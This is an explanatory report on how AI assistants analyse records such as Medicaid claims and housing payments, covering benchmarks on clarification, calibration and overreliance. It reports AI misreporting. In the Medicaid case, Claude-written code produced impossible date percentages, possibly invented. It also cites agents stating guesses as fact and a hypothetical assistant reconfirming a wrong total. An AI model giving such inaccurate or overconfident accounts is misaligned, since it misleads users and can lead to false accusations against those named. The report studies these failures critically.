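The person who ran the analysis concluded that Claude can find fraud, but the post reports no confirmed case. It shows only that Claude can find unusual bills and explain some of them. The publisher, not the model, decided to name all ten providers, including the four that the agent had classified as probably innocent.

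The second account, *How I Analyzed 227 Million Medicaid Records for Fraud*, is by someone with experience as a chief financial officer who had never programmed in Python. Over two days, Claude wrote more than 30 scripts and helped set up 24 tests for fraud. The tests flagged 6,112 providers and $23.5 billion in suspicious billing. The author then looked more closely at home health agencies in California and described two as virtually certain frauds.

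One of the main arguments is that a provider billed $27.3 million in a town of 20,000. That is about $1,367 per resident, 18 times the national average of $75. The author attributed this to "phantom patients", meaning people who didn't exist or never received care, rather than to a billing anomaly.

That conclusion assumes that the provider's patients live in the town where it is registered. Home care agencies send staff to people's homes and may serve a whole region from one office. Davis calls a billing address an imperfect guide to where care takes place, and Milliman points out that patients often cross county lines. At $75 per resident, one would expect $27.3 million for an area with 364,000 people. If other agencies share the work, the area would have to be larger. The account describes checks on addresses, licences and street photographs, but none on where the patients lived.

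Some of the other evidence can't have come from the file as published. The author reports that 61% of one provider's claims and 78% of another's fell on a single day of the month, and takes this as a sign of automated billing. According to AcademyHealth, the file gives only the month of each claim, written as the first day of that month, so every provider would have 100% of its claims on the first. The account doesn't mention another source of claim dates, so faulty code may have produced the percentages, or the model may have made them up. At least five of the 24 tests need exact dates or the amounts of individual claims, and the file has neither.

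This was partly Claude's error, because it wrote the code and suggested some of the tests, but the user could have noticed the mistake by looking at a few rows. The author thought the work combined human domain expertise with the model's technical skill. Financial experience may help someone recognise suspicious accounts, but it doesn't help them interpret a date column in a Medicaid file.

The account also gives a fraud probability of more than 99% to any provider that fails five or more tests. Failing five tests out of 24 is weaker evidence than that. Suppose the tests are independent and each one wrongly flags 10% of honest providers. The chance that an honest provider fails at least five is:

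1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) + P(4)] = 1 − 0.915 = 0.085

Here P(k) is the chance of failing exactly k tests. About 850 of every 10,000 honest providers would therefore receive a fraud probability above 99%. The real tests aren't independent either, because at least three of them compare billing with the size of the local population. One wrong assumption about where patients live could make an honest provider fail all three.

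Unlike DoltHub, the author withheld the providers' names, arguing that they deserved due process until the authorities could investigate. The author's analysis was less careful than DoltHub's, but withholding the names probably meant it did less harm to individual providers' reputations.

Both analyses used a version of Claude, so the model can't account for the difference between them. DoltHub's agent looked up what each of the ten providers did, which gave it a chance to find innocent explanations. In the second analysis, Claude and its user kept adding tests, which made the case look stronger, but they didn't check what the figures meant.

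### Withdrawal and return

HHS had withdrawn the file, and Milliman found it still unavailable on 2 April. On the same day, CMS filed its notice, which listed the file with "disclosure avoidance techniques applied". By June, HHS's online catalogue included the file under a slightly different name. The catalogue showed only one version, dated 9 February, so a newcomer could not tell from it what had changed.

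HHS withdrew the file to make improvements but did not say what they were. CMS's notice covers patients' privacy and confidential business information, and Milliman notes that the government had historically hidden the amounts that private Medicaid insurers paid to providers. A legal review therefore seems a more likely reason for the withdrawal than concern about mistaken accusations, though neither source establishes this. Copies remained on other websites in the meantime, so people could still analyse the original file.

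CMS seems to have given more guidance with its next Medicaid files, which cover drug spending and provider enrolment. Learn Laws' *CMS Unveils New Medicaid Data Assets to Enhance Transparency and Combat Fraud* (2026) summarises warnings that the data may include denied claims and that some repeated-digit codes stand for missing values. Without the second warning, a newcomer ranking providers by spending could mistake a placeholder code for one very large provider.

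### More suspects than anyone can check

In all these cases, an assistant let people judge records much faster than anyone could check them. If a careful check takes half an hour, checking the 6,112 Medicaid providers would take one person 3,056 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, while the analysis took two days. Checking the 2,000 VA contracts would take about six months. Half an hour is optimistic for a fraud case, since Davis points out that investigators need detailed claims and medical records.

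The analyses also produced results that looked finished and careful, such as a value of $34 million, a one-line reason for each grant and a 99% probability of fraud. Anthropic's study of chat logs found that people questioned Claude's reasoning less often when it produced something like a document or code, but these cases don't show whether their users did the same.

These cases also don't show what the same people would have done without an assistant, which probably differs from case to case. Lavingia said that nobody could review the contracts by hand in 30 days, so the alternative may have been a cruder search rather than careful reading. Fox's keyword list gives some idea of such a search, and it seems no more discerning than ChatGPT. The person who wrote the "phantom patients" analysis lacked the technical skills to work with such a large file, and without Claude might not have accused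 anyone. DoltHub might have published a simple ranking with the residential centre at the top and no explanation of its bills.

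## Tests of whether assistants notice missing assumptions

DoltHub's agent flagged some of its own false positives, but one session can't show how often an assistant will question its own reading of the records. Researchers can measure this by leaving necessary information out of a question or planting a problem in the data. They then record whether the assistant asks about it, states an assumption, or answers as if nothing were wrong.

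### Incomplete questions

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, usually with citations. To learn what people leave out, they collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who revised each question until the report satisfied them. In 176 pairs of first and final questions, the final question added information. Of these pairs, 45% had a first question that left out scope (such as a period or a population), 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer (such as what to compare). These figures come from only three people and only from questions that had already failed once, so they can't be used to estimate how often people leave out such information.

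The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing test sets. Another model scored each report on how well it answered the original, complete question. The table covers questions with all these details removed, and each range spans the three test sets.

| Agent | Fall in answer quality | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Gave no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
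| DR Tulu | 35–63% | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 26–65% | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40–60% | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When GPT-5.4 recognised a gap, it asked about it in 28% to 70% of cases, depending on the test set. The other two agents nearly always went ahead on an assumption. When only the scope was missing, which was the most common gap in the real questions, no agent asked more than 2% of the time.

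In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. One likely reason is that agents mostly recognise the largest gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing.

Removing details from the questions affected the citations much less than the answers. About 50% of the documents DR Tulu cited supported the claims they were cited for when the question was complete, and 51% did when all its details were removed. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 71% and 69%. In one example, the full question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score halved. A reader could check the sources in such a report, find that they support its claims, and still not realize that it answered a different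 question. An assistant could likewise quote the city's payment rules accurately while misreading code R.

Agents may fail to ask because they don't recognise a gap or because they recognise it and answer anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models labelled the ambiguous ones correctly, often 60% to 80% of the time. When told to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. But many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so their accuracy on the ambiguous ones partly reflects a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones.

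### Stopping too early

An agent that asks questions may still stop before it has the information it needs. In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 vague requests to turn into SQL, the standard database query language, and let it explore the database and question a simulated user. On the main test set of 171 requests, this interaction raised accuracy from 22.8% to 74.3%. The requests contained an average of 3.6 ambiguities, and the agent asked about 2.6 of them.

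Accuracy rose from 64.9% when the researchers told the agent to ask two questions to 88.9% when they told it to ask ten, but the agent also asked more unhelpful questions. When told to ask ten, it asked an average of 4.8 questions that matched a real ambiguity, 2.9 about details that didn't matter, and 1.8 that the simulated user couldn't answer.

Having the agent list its questions first helped less than one might expect. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3, usually because a few answers seemed sufficient. The researchers then kept the list outside the conversation and blocked the final query until the agent had asked or deliberately dropped every question.

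| Method | Questions asked | Ambiguities covered | Correct | Correct with every ambiguity covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides when to stop | 2.3 | 73.9% | 74.3% | 33.9% |
| Agent told to plan its questions | 3.3 | 80.8% | 79.5% | 42.1% |
| Enforced list | 4.2 | 87.5% | 81.3% | 49.1% |

In the first row, more than half of the correct answers rested on at least one guess that the agent never raised. The enforced list reduced such lucky guesses, but it didn't always produce more correct answers. On a second set of 225 requests, accuracy was 67.1% both with and without the list.

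Giving agents more data seems to make them ask fewer questions. When the researchers loaded all the database information at the start, the agent asked less and was less accurate on all three of their test sets. Su and Cardie also found that supplying relevant passages made clarifying questions even rarer. A newcomer who uploads the whole housing register may therefore get fewer questions than one who describes it, even though the register doesn't explain R.

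These results probably overstate the agent's ability. The researchers kept only requests that it could solve once someone had clarified everything, and their simulated user could draw on the reference answers, which a domain novice doesn't have.

### Missing wishes and missing facts

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) is a benchmark with three faulty versions of each of 750 programming problems. One version omits the goal, one omits a premise (such as the order in which to sort a list), and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems after clarification and 9% without it. Vague terms hurt performance the most, perhaps because a request that contains one still looks complete.

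Over a whole conversation, the eleven agents tested recovered between 39% and 95% of the missing premises. GPT5-Coder did best and needed the fewest turns. But the instructions encouraged every agent to seek clarification, so the scores don't measure how agents perform when someone simply types a question.

In all three kinds of gap, the person making the request knows what is missing, but requests about institutional records often leave out a fact about the data that the person doesn't know.

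| Gap | Example from the housing register | How to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing goal | "Look at the March payments" | Ask the user what she wants to find out |
| Missing premise | Whether "March" means the date of payment or the month the aid was for | Ask the user which she means |
| Vague term | Whether "overpaid" means above $900 or above what the household was entitled to | Ask the user which she means |
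| Missing fact | What R marks | Read the codebook or run a query |

A clarifying question is about what the user wants and can fill the first three gaps, but the last one needs an assumption check. The two are easy to confuse because an assistant can phrase either as a question to the user. It is sensible to ask a newcomer "Do you want payments dated in March?" but not "Is R a repeat payment?", because she may guess yes. The assistant would then treat her guess as an instruction, and both of them would seem to support the $2,700 total.

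Tests of clarification are therefore weak evidence of whether an assistant would discover what R means. The text-to-SQL study did include gaps in domain knowledge, but an agent could fill them by asking the simulated user, so it could score perfectly even if it didn't habitually open codebooks.

An assistant shouldn't ask about everything either. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) separates gaps that a system can reasonably fill from gaps that it can't. If someone asks for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen, the system can choose sensible months and years and disclose its choice. If they ask only for "the average temperature", it has no basis for choosing a place. The city decided what R means when it designed the register, so an assistant can't settle the meaning by picking a sensible reading, even though "repeat", "refund" and "reversal" are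 all sensible.

Gomm and colleagues examined 15 sets of test questions about tables and found that the sets mix these types without distinguishing them. Many questions also contain column names or exact values that only someone familiar with the data would know. An assistant's score on those questions may overstate how well it would serve a newcomer, who doesn't know which column to mention.

### False premises in the question

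A leading question such as "Why did these 600 households get too much?" has a false premise rather than missing information. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested models on 1,000 real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models answered both halves equally fluently. When the researchers asked one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, directly whether the premises were sound, its average score was 0.93 for sound premises and 0.84 for false ones, so it accepted most of the false premises too.

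Models differ widely on easier cases. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model built to run on a user's device with 110 questions about things such as nonexistent entities. The model invented an answer 69% of the time. The rates for other small models were more than 40 percentage points lower.

A model can sometimes use general knowledge to reject an invented entity, but not to determine whether 600 households in one city were overpaid. Some false assumptions are also about method. *XYBench* (2026) argues that tests of factual premises miss these, because a request can contain no false statement and still rely on a procedure that won't achieve its goal. "Add up every March row for each household" is one such request.

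### Codebooks and organisational databases

Other benchmarks test whether an assistant can use documentation that explains the data. *EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,066 questions built from real company data, 96% of which require business knowledge that is in neither the question nor the table structure. The best of the eight systems tested, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 6.8% correctly without the relevant business document and 15.9% with it. The study also tested human experts on a sample of 212 questions.

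| Material supplied with the question | Claude Code | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Table structure and the full business document | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Table structure and only the relevant rules | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The agent's score more than doubled when it had the document, which is a good argument for supplying a codebook. But the agent still failed four times out of five when someone had already picked out the right rules, so finding the rules was not its only problem. Some of these failures come from mistakes other than misreading a field, because many of the questions need very long queries and an answer counts only if the whole result matches.

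Agents did much better on US government surveys. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could reproduce 505 published findings from 17 surveys, using codebooks and manuals that averaged about 200,000 words. GPT-5, now an old model, came within 5% of the published figure on 69% of the questions. The researchers attribute this partly to keyword searching, since its score fell to 58% without the search tool. They also think GPT-5 already knew the conventions of such surveys, because it often guessed variable names before looking them up. Guessing could lead to errors on a city's housing register, where the assistant would have no such knowledge and its guess about R could still look reasonable.

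In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) asked agents to convert data from eight published studies of mouse brains into a common format. In early trials, the agents often guessed what a field meant from its name and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. Zhang and Branson therefore required them to inspect the data, record their findings on a worksheet, and compare the paper, the code and the data before converting anything. Even then, only 11 of 48 runs passed every check on the result. Newer models and different instructions improved the results, but no combination eliminated the failures.

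Some failures looked like successes. For example, one agent grouped the brain recordings into time periods so coarse that it erased much of the activity, yet the final analysis scored better than the researchers' own. Agents asked to review the work also did not reliably catch errors unless they had a correct solution to compare it with. Asking a second assistant to check the first is therefore a weak safeguard when neither has the codebook.

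Data can also be out of date without causing any error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave five agents deliberately faulty data, and all five did worst when it was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The best agent handled 29 of 40 such cases and the worst handled 13. When asked for India's current population, three of the five gave a figure from the 2011 census, although the data included the year. Officials made a similar mistake when they treated old citizenship records as current.

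The test closest to ordinary office use comes from a large online marketplace. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 50 business questions to the company's own analytics agent three times each. With the stronger of two models, the agent changed its source tables or its interpretation between runs on 41 of the 50 questions. In 15 of 30 runs on finance questions, it used a table other than the approved one. One of those 15 answers was within about 0.3% of the correct revenue figure, so a manager who compared the totals would have seen nothing wrong.

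A user who asks a question once sees only one of these interpretations. Asking it again may reveal that the agent is guessing, but answers that agree may all rest on the same misreading.

Scores on data-analysis tests may also overstate how closely agents read the data. *DSGym* (2026) removed the data files from three well-known tests, and agents kept more than half of their original accuracy on two of them. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) scrambled datasets to destroy every relationship in them, and an agent sometimes still reported a strong one. An agent can apparently rely on what is usually true of such data, which is riskiest when a local rule makes the data unusual.

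### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

If an assistant expressed less confidence in R than in its arithmetic, a newcomer would know to check R. Recent evidence that stated confidence works this way is mixed at best. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so a high figure mostly reflected which model was asked. The task is narrow, and stated confidence may be more informative on other tasks.

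Results are slightly better for agents that carry out longer tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting agents to report confidence. All three overstated the agents' actual success rates, but the figures had some value for ranking. A user could reasonably check the results with the lowest reported confidence first, as long as she didn't take "90%" to mean a nine-in-ten chance of success.

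Even perfect calibration might not help her because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a model can achieve it by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers given with that confidence. In the earlier example, the assistant might report 88% confidence in its answer to each of the 100 questions about the housing register.

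| Questions | Number | Correct | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 90 | 95% | 88% | −7 points |
| Codes such as R | 10 | 25% | 88% | +63 points |
| All | 100 | 88% | 88% | 0 points |

The calibration error is zero because every answer falls into the same 88% group, but the newcomer cannot tell from the assistant's confidence that the answers to the ten questions about codes need checking.

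Developers can train agents to give more useful confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded small models playing text-based games when their stated confidence matched how the task turned out. The agents got better at recognising early which tasks they would fail, without becoming worse at the tasks. They did not clearly get better at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Institutional records, unlike games, don't show whether an assistant has succeeded. To train an assistant this way on records, developers would need many questions whose correct readings someone had already established from codebooks or from the staff who keep the records.

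## Assistant behaviours that lead users to check

When an assistant recognises that it doesn't know what R means, that helps only if someone then finds out the meaning. Researchers have tried several ways of getting people to question an AI answer, such as delaying it, attaching a critique or showing its source. None of the experiments below used records with a misleading code, so they are better evidence of which methods change people's behaviour than of how many newcomers would discover a reversal.

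### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

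| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Suggestion after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The obstacles reduced overreliance without lowering overall accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, people still did far better with no AI. The three obstacles did not differ significantly in effect, and these figures combine them, so the figures are weak evidence for deciding first in particular. This fits the mixed results for delayed and requested help in the confidence experiments. Buçinca and colleagues asked how far people trusted the AI, but not how sure they were of each answer, so we can't tell whether the obstacles reduced overconfidence.

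Questions may lead users to check more than explanations do. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked about 200 people to judge whether statements were logically valid. People spotted more flawed statements when the AI phrased its feedback as a question than when it explained its verdict. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people more eager to verify information elsewhere. But unlike the meaning of R, a logical flaw can be found by reading the statement carefully.

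*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard assistant with three alternatives. The 85 participants, mostly students, each used one of the four to learn an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle.

- The explain-back version asked users to put its answer into their own words and then corrected them.
- The contrast version offered counterarguments and common misconceptions.
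- The hints version guided users a step at a time and held back the solution.

On the puzzle, the hints group earned clearly better grades than the standard group, which averaged 1.40 out of 4. No other difference in grades from the standard group was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the extra thinking apparently didn't feel like much extra work.

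The explain-back version comes closest to a test of overconfidence. On the concept task, its users averaged 2.36 out of 3 and rated their understanding at 4.32 out of 5. Users of the standard assistant averaged 1.90 and rated their understanding at 4.65. Higher grades with lower self-ratings are consistent with less overconfidence, but chance could explain the difference in grades, and a rating of 5 doesn't mean someone expects full marks. The alternatives also gave shorter answers and offered quizzes and summaries, which may account for some of the benefit.

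Asking users to explain an answer back and giving them hints would both be hard to transfer to a housing register. A newcomer could correctly explain that the query adds up every March entry for each household and still not know that R marks a reversal. An assistant can give useful hints about a puzzle because it can work out the solution, but it may not be able to work out what R means.

### Showing the source

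Looking up R means comparing a claim with a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a similar task in which 162 people judged 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, one saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and one saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

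| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |

The two estimates follow from the other figures. Let r be the share of right answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers that they caught. Then:

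correct judgements = 0.7r + 0.3w

answers accepted = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6w − 0.3. For the explanation group, that difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so w is about 0.41.

People who read an explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers, and they were just as confident as everyone else. A fluent paragraph on why R must mean "repeat payment" could mislead a newcomer in the same way. The codebook's line about R would probably help her more.

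The experiment may exaggerate the harm, because Irons and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the explanations to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but the same model produced both the answers and the explanations. A model told to look for faults might do better. Three of the 18 practitioners whom Spivak and colleagues interviewed already relied on the same model or another one to check the work.

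*Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

A source helps only if people open it. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had barely used the supporting material, so their results don't measure how often people would look. In 2023, other researchers gave 404 people difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. People without AI searched the internet for about 93% of the questions, while those who saw an AI answer searched for about 19%. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and people who saw the AI's answers got 64% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people without AI. Much of this difference may have come from people searching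 less.

Some participants saw a version of the AI that began half of its answers with words such as "I'm not sure, but". They got 73% right, almost as many as people without AI. They also searched more often after a hedged answer (34%) than after an unhedged one (23%). Impersonal wording, such as "It's unclear, but", had a smaller effect on accuracy, which could be due to chance. The researchers had added the hedges at random to right and wrong answers alike, so a hedge did not indicate which answers to doubt. The hedges seem to have improved accuracy because people looked for themselves after reading them. People's average confidence in their final answers barely differed between the groups.

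### Critiques attached to suggestions

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested "provocations", short critiques attached to an AI's suggestions, on a task closer to institutional records. Twelve spreadsheet users shortlisted grant applications from charities around Cambridge, England, and another twelve shortlisted films. An AI suggested criteria for ranking the rows, and half of the participants also saw a critique beside each criterion, for example that a more detailed proposal does not guarantee success.

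Participants' comments as they worked were encouraging. Some thought of information that the dataset lacked. One, who knew little about charities, realised that a new charity would have had no time to build a track record. But the critiques made no significant difference to how varied the shortlists were, how people used the tool, or how reflective they rated themselves overall. There was also no correct shortlist, so the study couldn't measure accuracy.

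In one result that went the wrong way, people who saw critiques agreed less that they had considered whether the AI could be wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, against 4.1). With 24 people and dozens of questionnaire items, this could easily be chance. It could also mean that seeing a critique makes people feel the AI's answer has already been questioned for them.

### Seven behaviours for an assistant

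These experiments and the earlier evidence suggest seven things an assistant could do when a newcomer asks about records. "Untested" in the table means there seems to be no published test with users.

| Behaviour | Grade | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State what one row and each decisive code mean, with the source | Tested elsewhere | Retrieved paragraphs helped people catch wrong answers about news articles |
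| Rank unverified assumptions by how far each would change the answer | Untested | Unranked critiques had no clear effect on shortlists |
| Run a query that separates rival explanations | Untested | Random examples helped people more than examples chosen to fit their guess in a number puzzle |
| Ask what the user expects before showing the result | Tested elsewhere | Deciding first was one of three obstacles that reduced overreliance on meal advice |
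| Say what the data cannot show | Tested on a data task, with no measured benefit | Some critiques pointed to information missing from the grant list |
| Name the document or office that could settle the matter | Untested | Questions made people keener to verify logical statements |
| Withhold words such as "fraud" until the check is done | Untested | None |

**Row and code meanings.** If misreading a code would change the answer, the assistant should quote the codebook's entry for it instead of paraphrasing. If the assistant has no codebook, it should say that the code's meaning is unknown. The panels that Law and colleagues tested on website records come close to this, but they show how the assistant calculated a figure and don't explain the codes behind it.

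To rank assumptions, the assistant can rerun the query under each alternative one and count the households that would leave or join the list. These figures for the invented register are examples.

| Assumption behind the list of 600 | Rival assumption | Households that would leave or join |
|---|---|---|
| R rows add to the total | R rows reduce the total | 585 leave |
| "March" means the payment date | "March" means the month the aid was for | 30 leave, 20 join |
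| Two registrations at one address are two households | They are one household | 25 join |

Counting additions and removals matters because a list's contents can change while its length stays the same. If 30 households left a list of 600 and 30 others joined, the list would still have 600 names, but 30 would be new.

An assistant could also multiply each change by the probability that the rival assumption is right. Its probability estimates may be poor, but that hardly matters here. Even with a 10% chance of a reversal, the expected change would be 58.5 households, more than the 50 that would change if the rival reading of "March" were certain. Once someone has settled R, the assistant should rank the remaining assumptions again, because a change of six households matters far more on a list of 15 than on a list of 600.

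A query can separate rival explanations only if they predict different results. Checking whether each R row follows an equal payment to the same household can rule out an unrelated extra payment, but not a repeat payment, which would also follow an equal payment. A total from outside the register can separate the remaining explanations. Suppose the P rows for March add up to $7.74 million and the R rows to $0.54 million, and the city's budget report lists March spending as $7.20 million, which is the P total minus the R total.

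| Reading of R | Predicted spending |
|---|---|
| A repeat payment, which adds to the total | $8.28 million |
| A note that moves no money | $7.74 million |
| A reversal, which reduces the total | $7.20 million |

Only the reversal matches. This gives the newcomer strong evidence from outside the register, though not proof, because the budget office might count payments differently.

**Asking for an expectation.** A newcomer who writes down "perhaps 20 households" before running a query has a reason to check a result of 600. But telling an assistant her estimate can also make it more likely to agree with her, as the experiments on sycophancy showed. One solution is to store the estimate where the model can't read it until the query has run. Writing down an expectation will also help less if she is already convinced that the city wastes money, because she may then expect a number close to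 600.

**Stating the register's limits and avoiding accusations.** The assistant should tell the user that the register can't show whether a caseworker granted an exception on paper, and name the team that keeps the case files. It should also describe the list as "households whose recorded March entries add up to more than $900". Calling the households "overpaid" assumes that the money arrived and that no exception applied, and "fraud" also assumes an intention to deceive, which the register doesn't record.

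### The housing question, asked twice

Suppose the newcomer asks a standard assistant which households received more than $900 in March. It writes a query, adds up all the entries for each household, and reports that 600 households exceeded the limit, some by as much as $1,800. It offers to turn the table into a chart. When she asks whether it is sure, it runs the query again, gets the same result and confirms it. After a four-minute conversation with no arithmetic errors, she starts an article headed "City overpaid 600 families".

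Now suppose she puts the same question to an assistant with the seven behaviours. Before showing a result, it asks roughly how many households she expects, and she types 20. It then reports that the answer depends on a code, R, which the file doesn't explain. The list has 600 households if R rows add to the total and 15 if they reduce it. The assistant shows her the household with three $900 entries as a real example of the problem. It compares the three readings of R with the city's budget report and finds that only a reversal matches.

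The assistant answers, "Fifteen households have recorded entries above the limit, if R marks a reversal. The housing office's codebook would confirm this." It adds that a reversal may have posted in April and that the register doesn't record exceptions. She emails the housing office to request the codebook and ask about the 15 households. She doesn't have a headline yet, but she has avoided wrongly accusing 585 households.

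In the better conversation, the assistant has to notice an unexplained code, calculate the answer both ways and find an outside total, but it doesn't have to know what R means. The newcomer still has to send the email. If she treats "R marks a reversal" as settled and publishes the 15 names that afternoon, she is again relying on an unchecked belief, although this one is much more likely to be true.

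### The costs of prompting

Clarifying questions from an assistant can make people check less. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to judge AI recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. Each scenario listed three firm requirements. Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement. For example, one recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive, although the scenario required installation within one week.

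| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Confidence in using the recommendation unchanged (0–100) | 61 | 68 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

People's general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey about trust would not have detected the change. Among people who answered the assistant's questions, the effect was strongest on the topics it had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a fault in one of those topics and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

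Part of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of the better match from the effect of feeling understood, but neither justifies overlooking a missed deadline.

The same could happen with the register. The assistant asks whether "March" means the date of payment, a sensible question that the newcomer can answer. She answers, sees her choice reflected in the table, and feels that she and the assistant have dealt with the March payments. She may then be less likely to look at the code column than if the assistant had asked nothing.

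A completed checklist carries a similar risk. Ticks beside "duplicates removed", "missing dates checked" and "totals recalculated" have nothing to do with R, but they look thorough. Zheng and colleagues suggest showing people which points an exchange has settled and which remain open, but warn that marking a whole topic as covered could make matters worse. An assistant could therefore put the unverified assumptions at the top of its answer and the completed checks somewhere less prominent.

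People also ignore warnings, especially vague ones. At the end of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues pointed out each fault and asked people whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific fault still kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected something was wrong kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). These answers rely on memory, but the results suggest that making a newcomer uneasy helps little unless the assistant also tells her what to look at.

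One participant in Drosos and colleagues' study was used to seeing and ignoring "fluff" warnings, and wanted the tool to show rows where a criterion went wrong. Optional prompts are also easy to skip. In Eleftheriou and colleagues' experiment, users of the contrast version saw roughly 2.5 quizzes per task and answered about 0.8.

Fewer warnings may work better. Suppose 10 of 100 answers about a register depend on a misread code. An assistant that attaches three standard warnings to every answer produces 300 warnings, of which at most 10, or about 3%, concern a real problem. An assistant that warns only when a different assumption would substantially change the answer might issue 20 warnings and catch eight of the ten problems, so 40% of its warnings would matter. It would miss two problems, but users might still be reading the warnings when an important one appeared. *When Copilot Becomes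 Autopilot* (2024), which describes an earlier prototype of provocations, left open when to show provocations and in what form.

Prompts can also annoy people. Buçinca and colleagues' participants found the designs with obstacles more complex than the one that showed suggestions immediately. Those who trusted the AI or liked the system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that kept only the features its users rated highly might remove the ones that protect them. However, several of Drosos and colleagues' participants wanted critiques for important or exploratory work, but not for a quick job. An assistant could answer a casual question about total spending straight away and save its fuller checks for lists that name people.

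Domain novices will also be unable to answer some questions, and can only guess what the code R means, for example. The assistant should direct questions about the records to the codebook or the office, and if the user answers "I don't know", it should leave the assumption open. Guesses do more harm when an agent stops asking after a few answers, because an early guess may be the only answer it gets.

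The remaining cost is suspicion of sound results. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people who saw retrieved paragraphs caught about 40 more of every 100 wrong answers than people who saw explanations, but they also rejected about 14 more of every 100 right ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on e, the share of answers that are wrong. The two methods produce equally accurate judgements when:

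0.40 × e = 0.14 × (1 − e)

This gives e of about 26%. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was wrong only 12% of the time, they would judge more answers correctly with the persuasive explanations than with the paragraphs.

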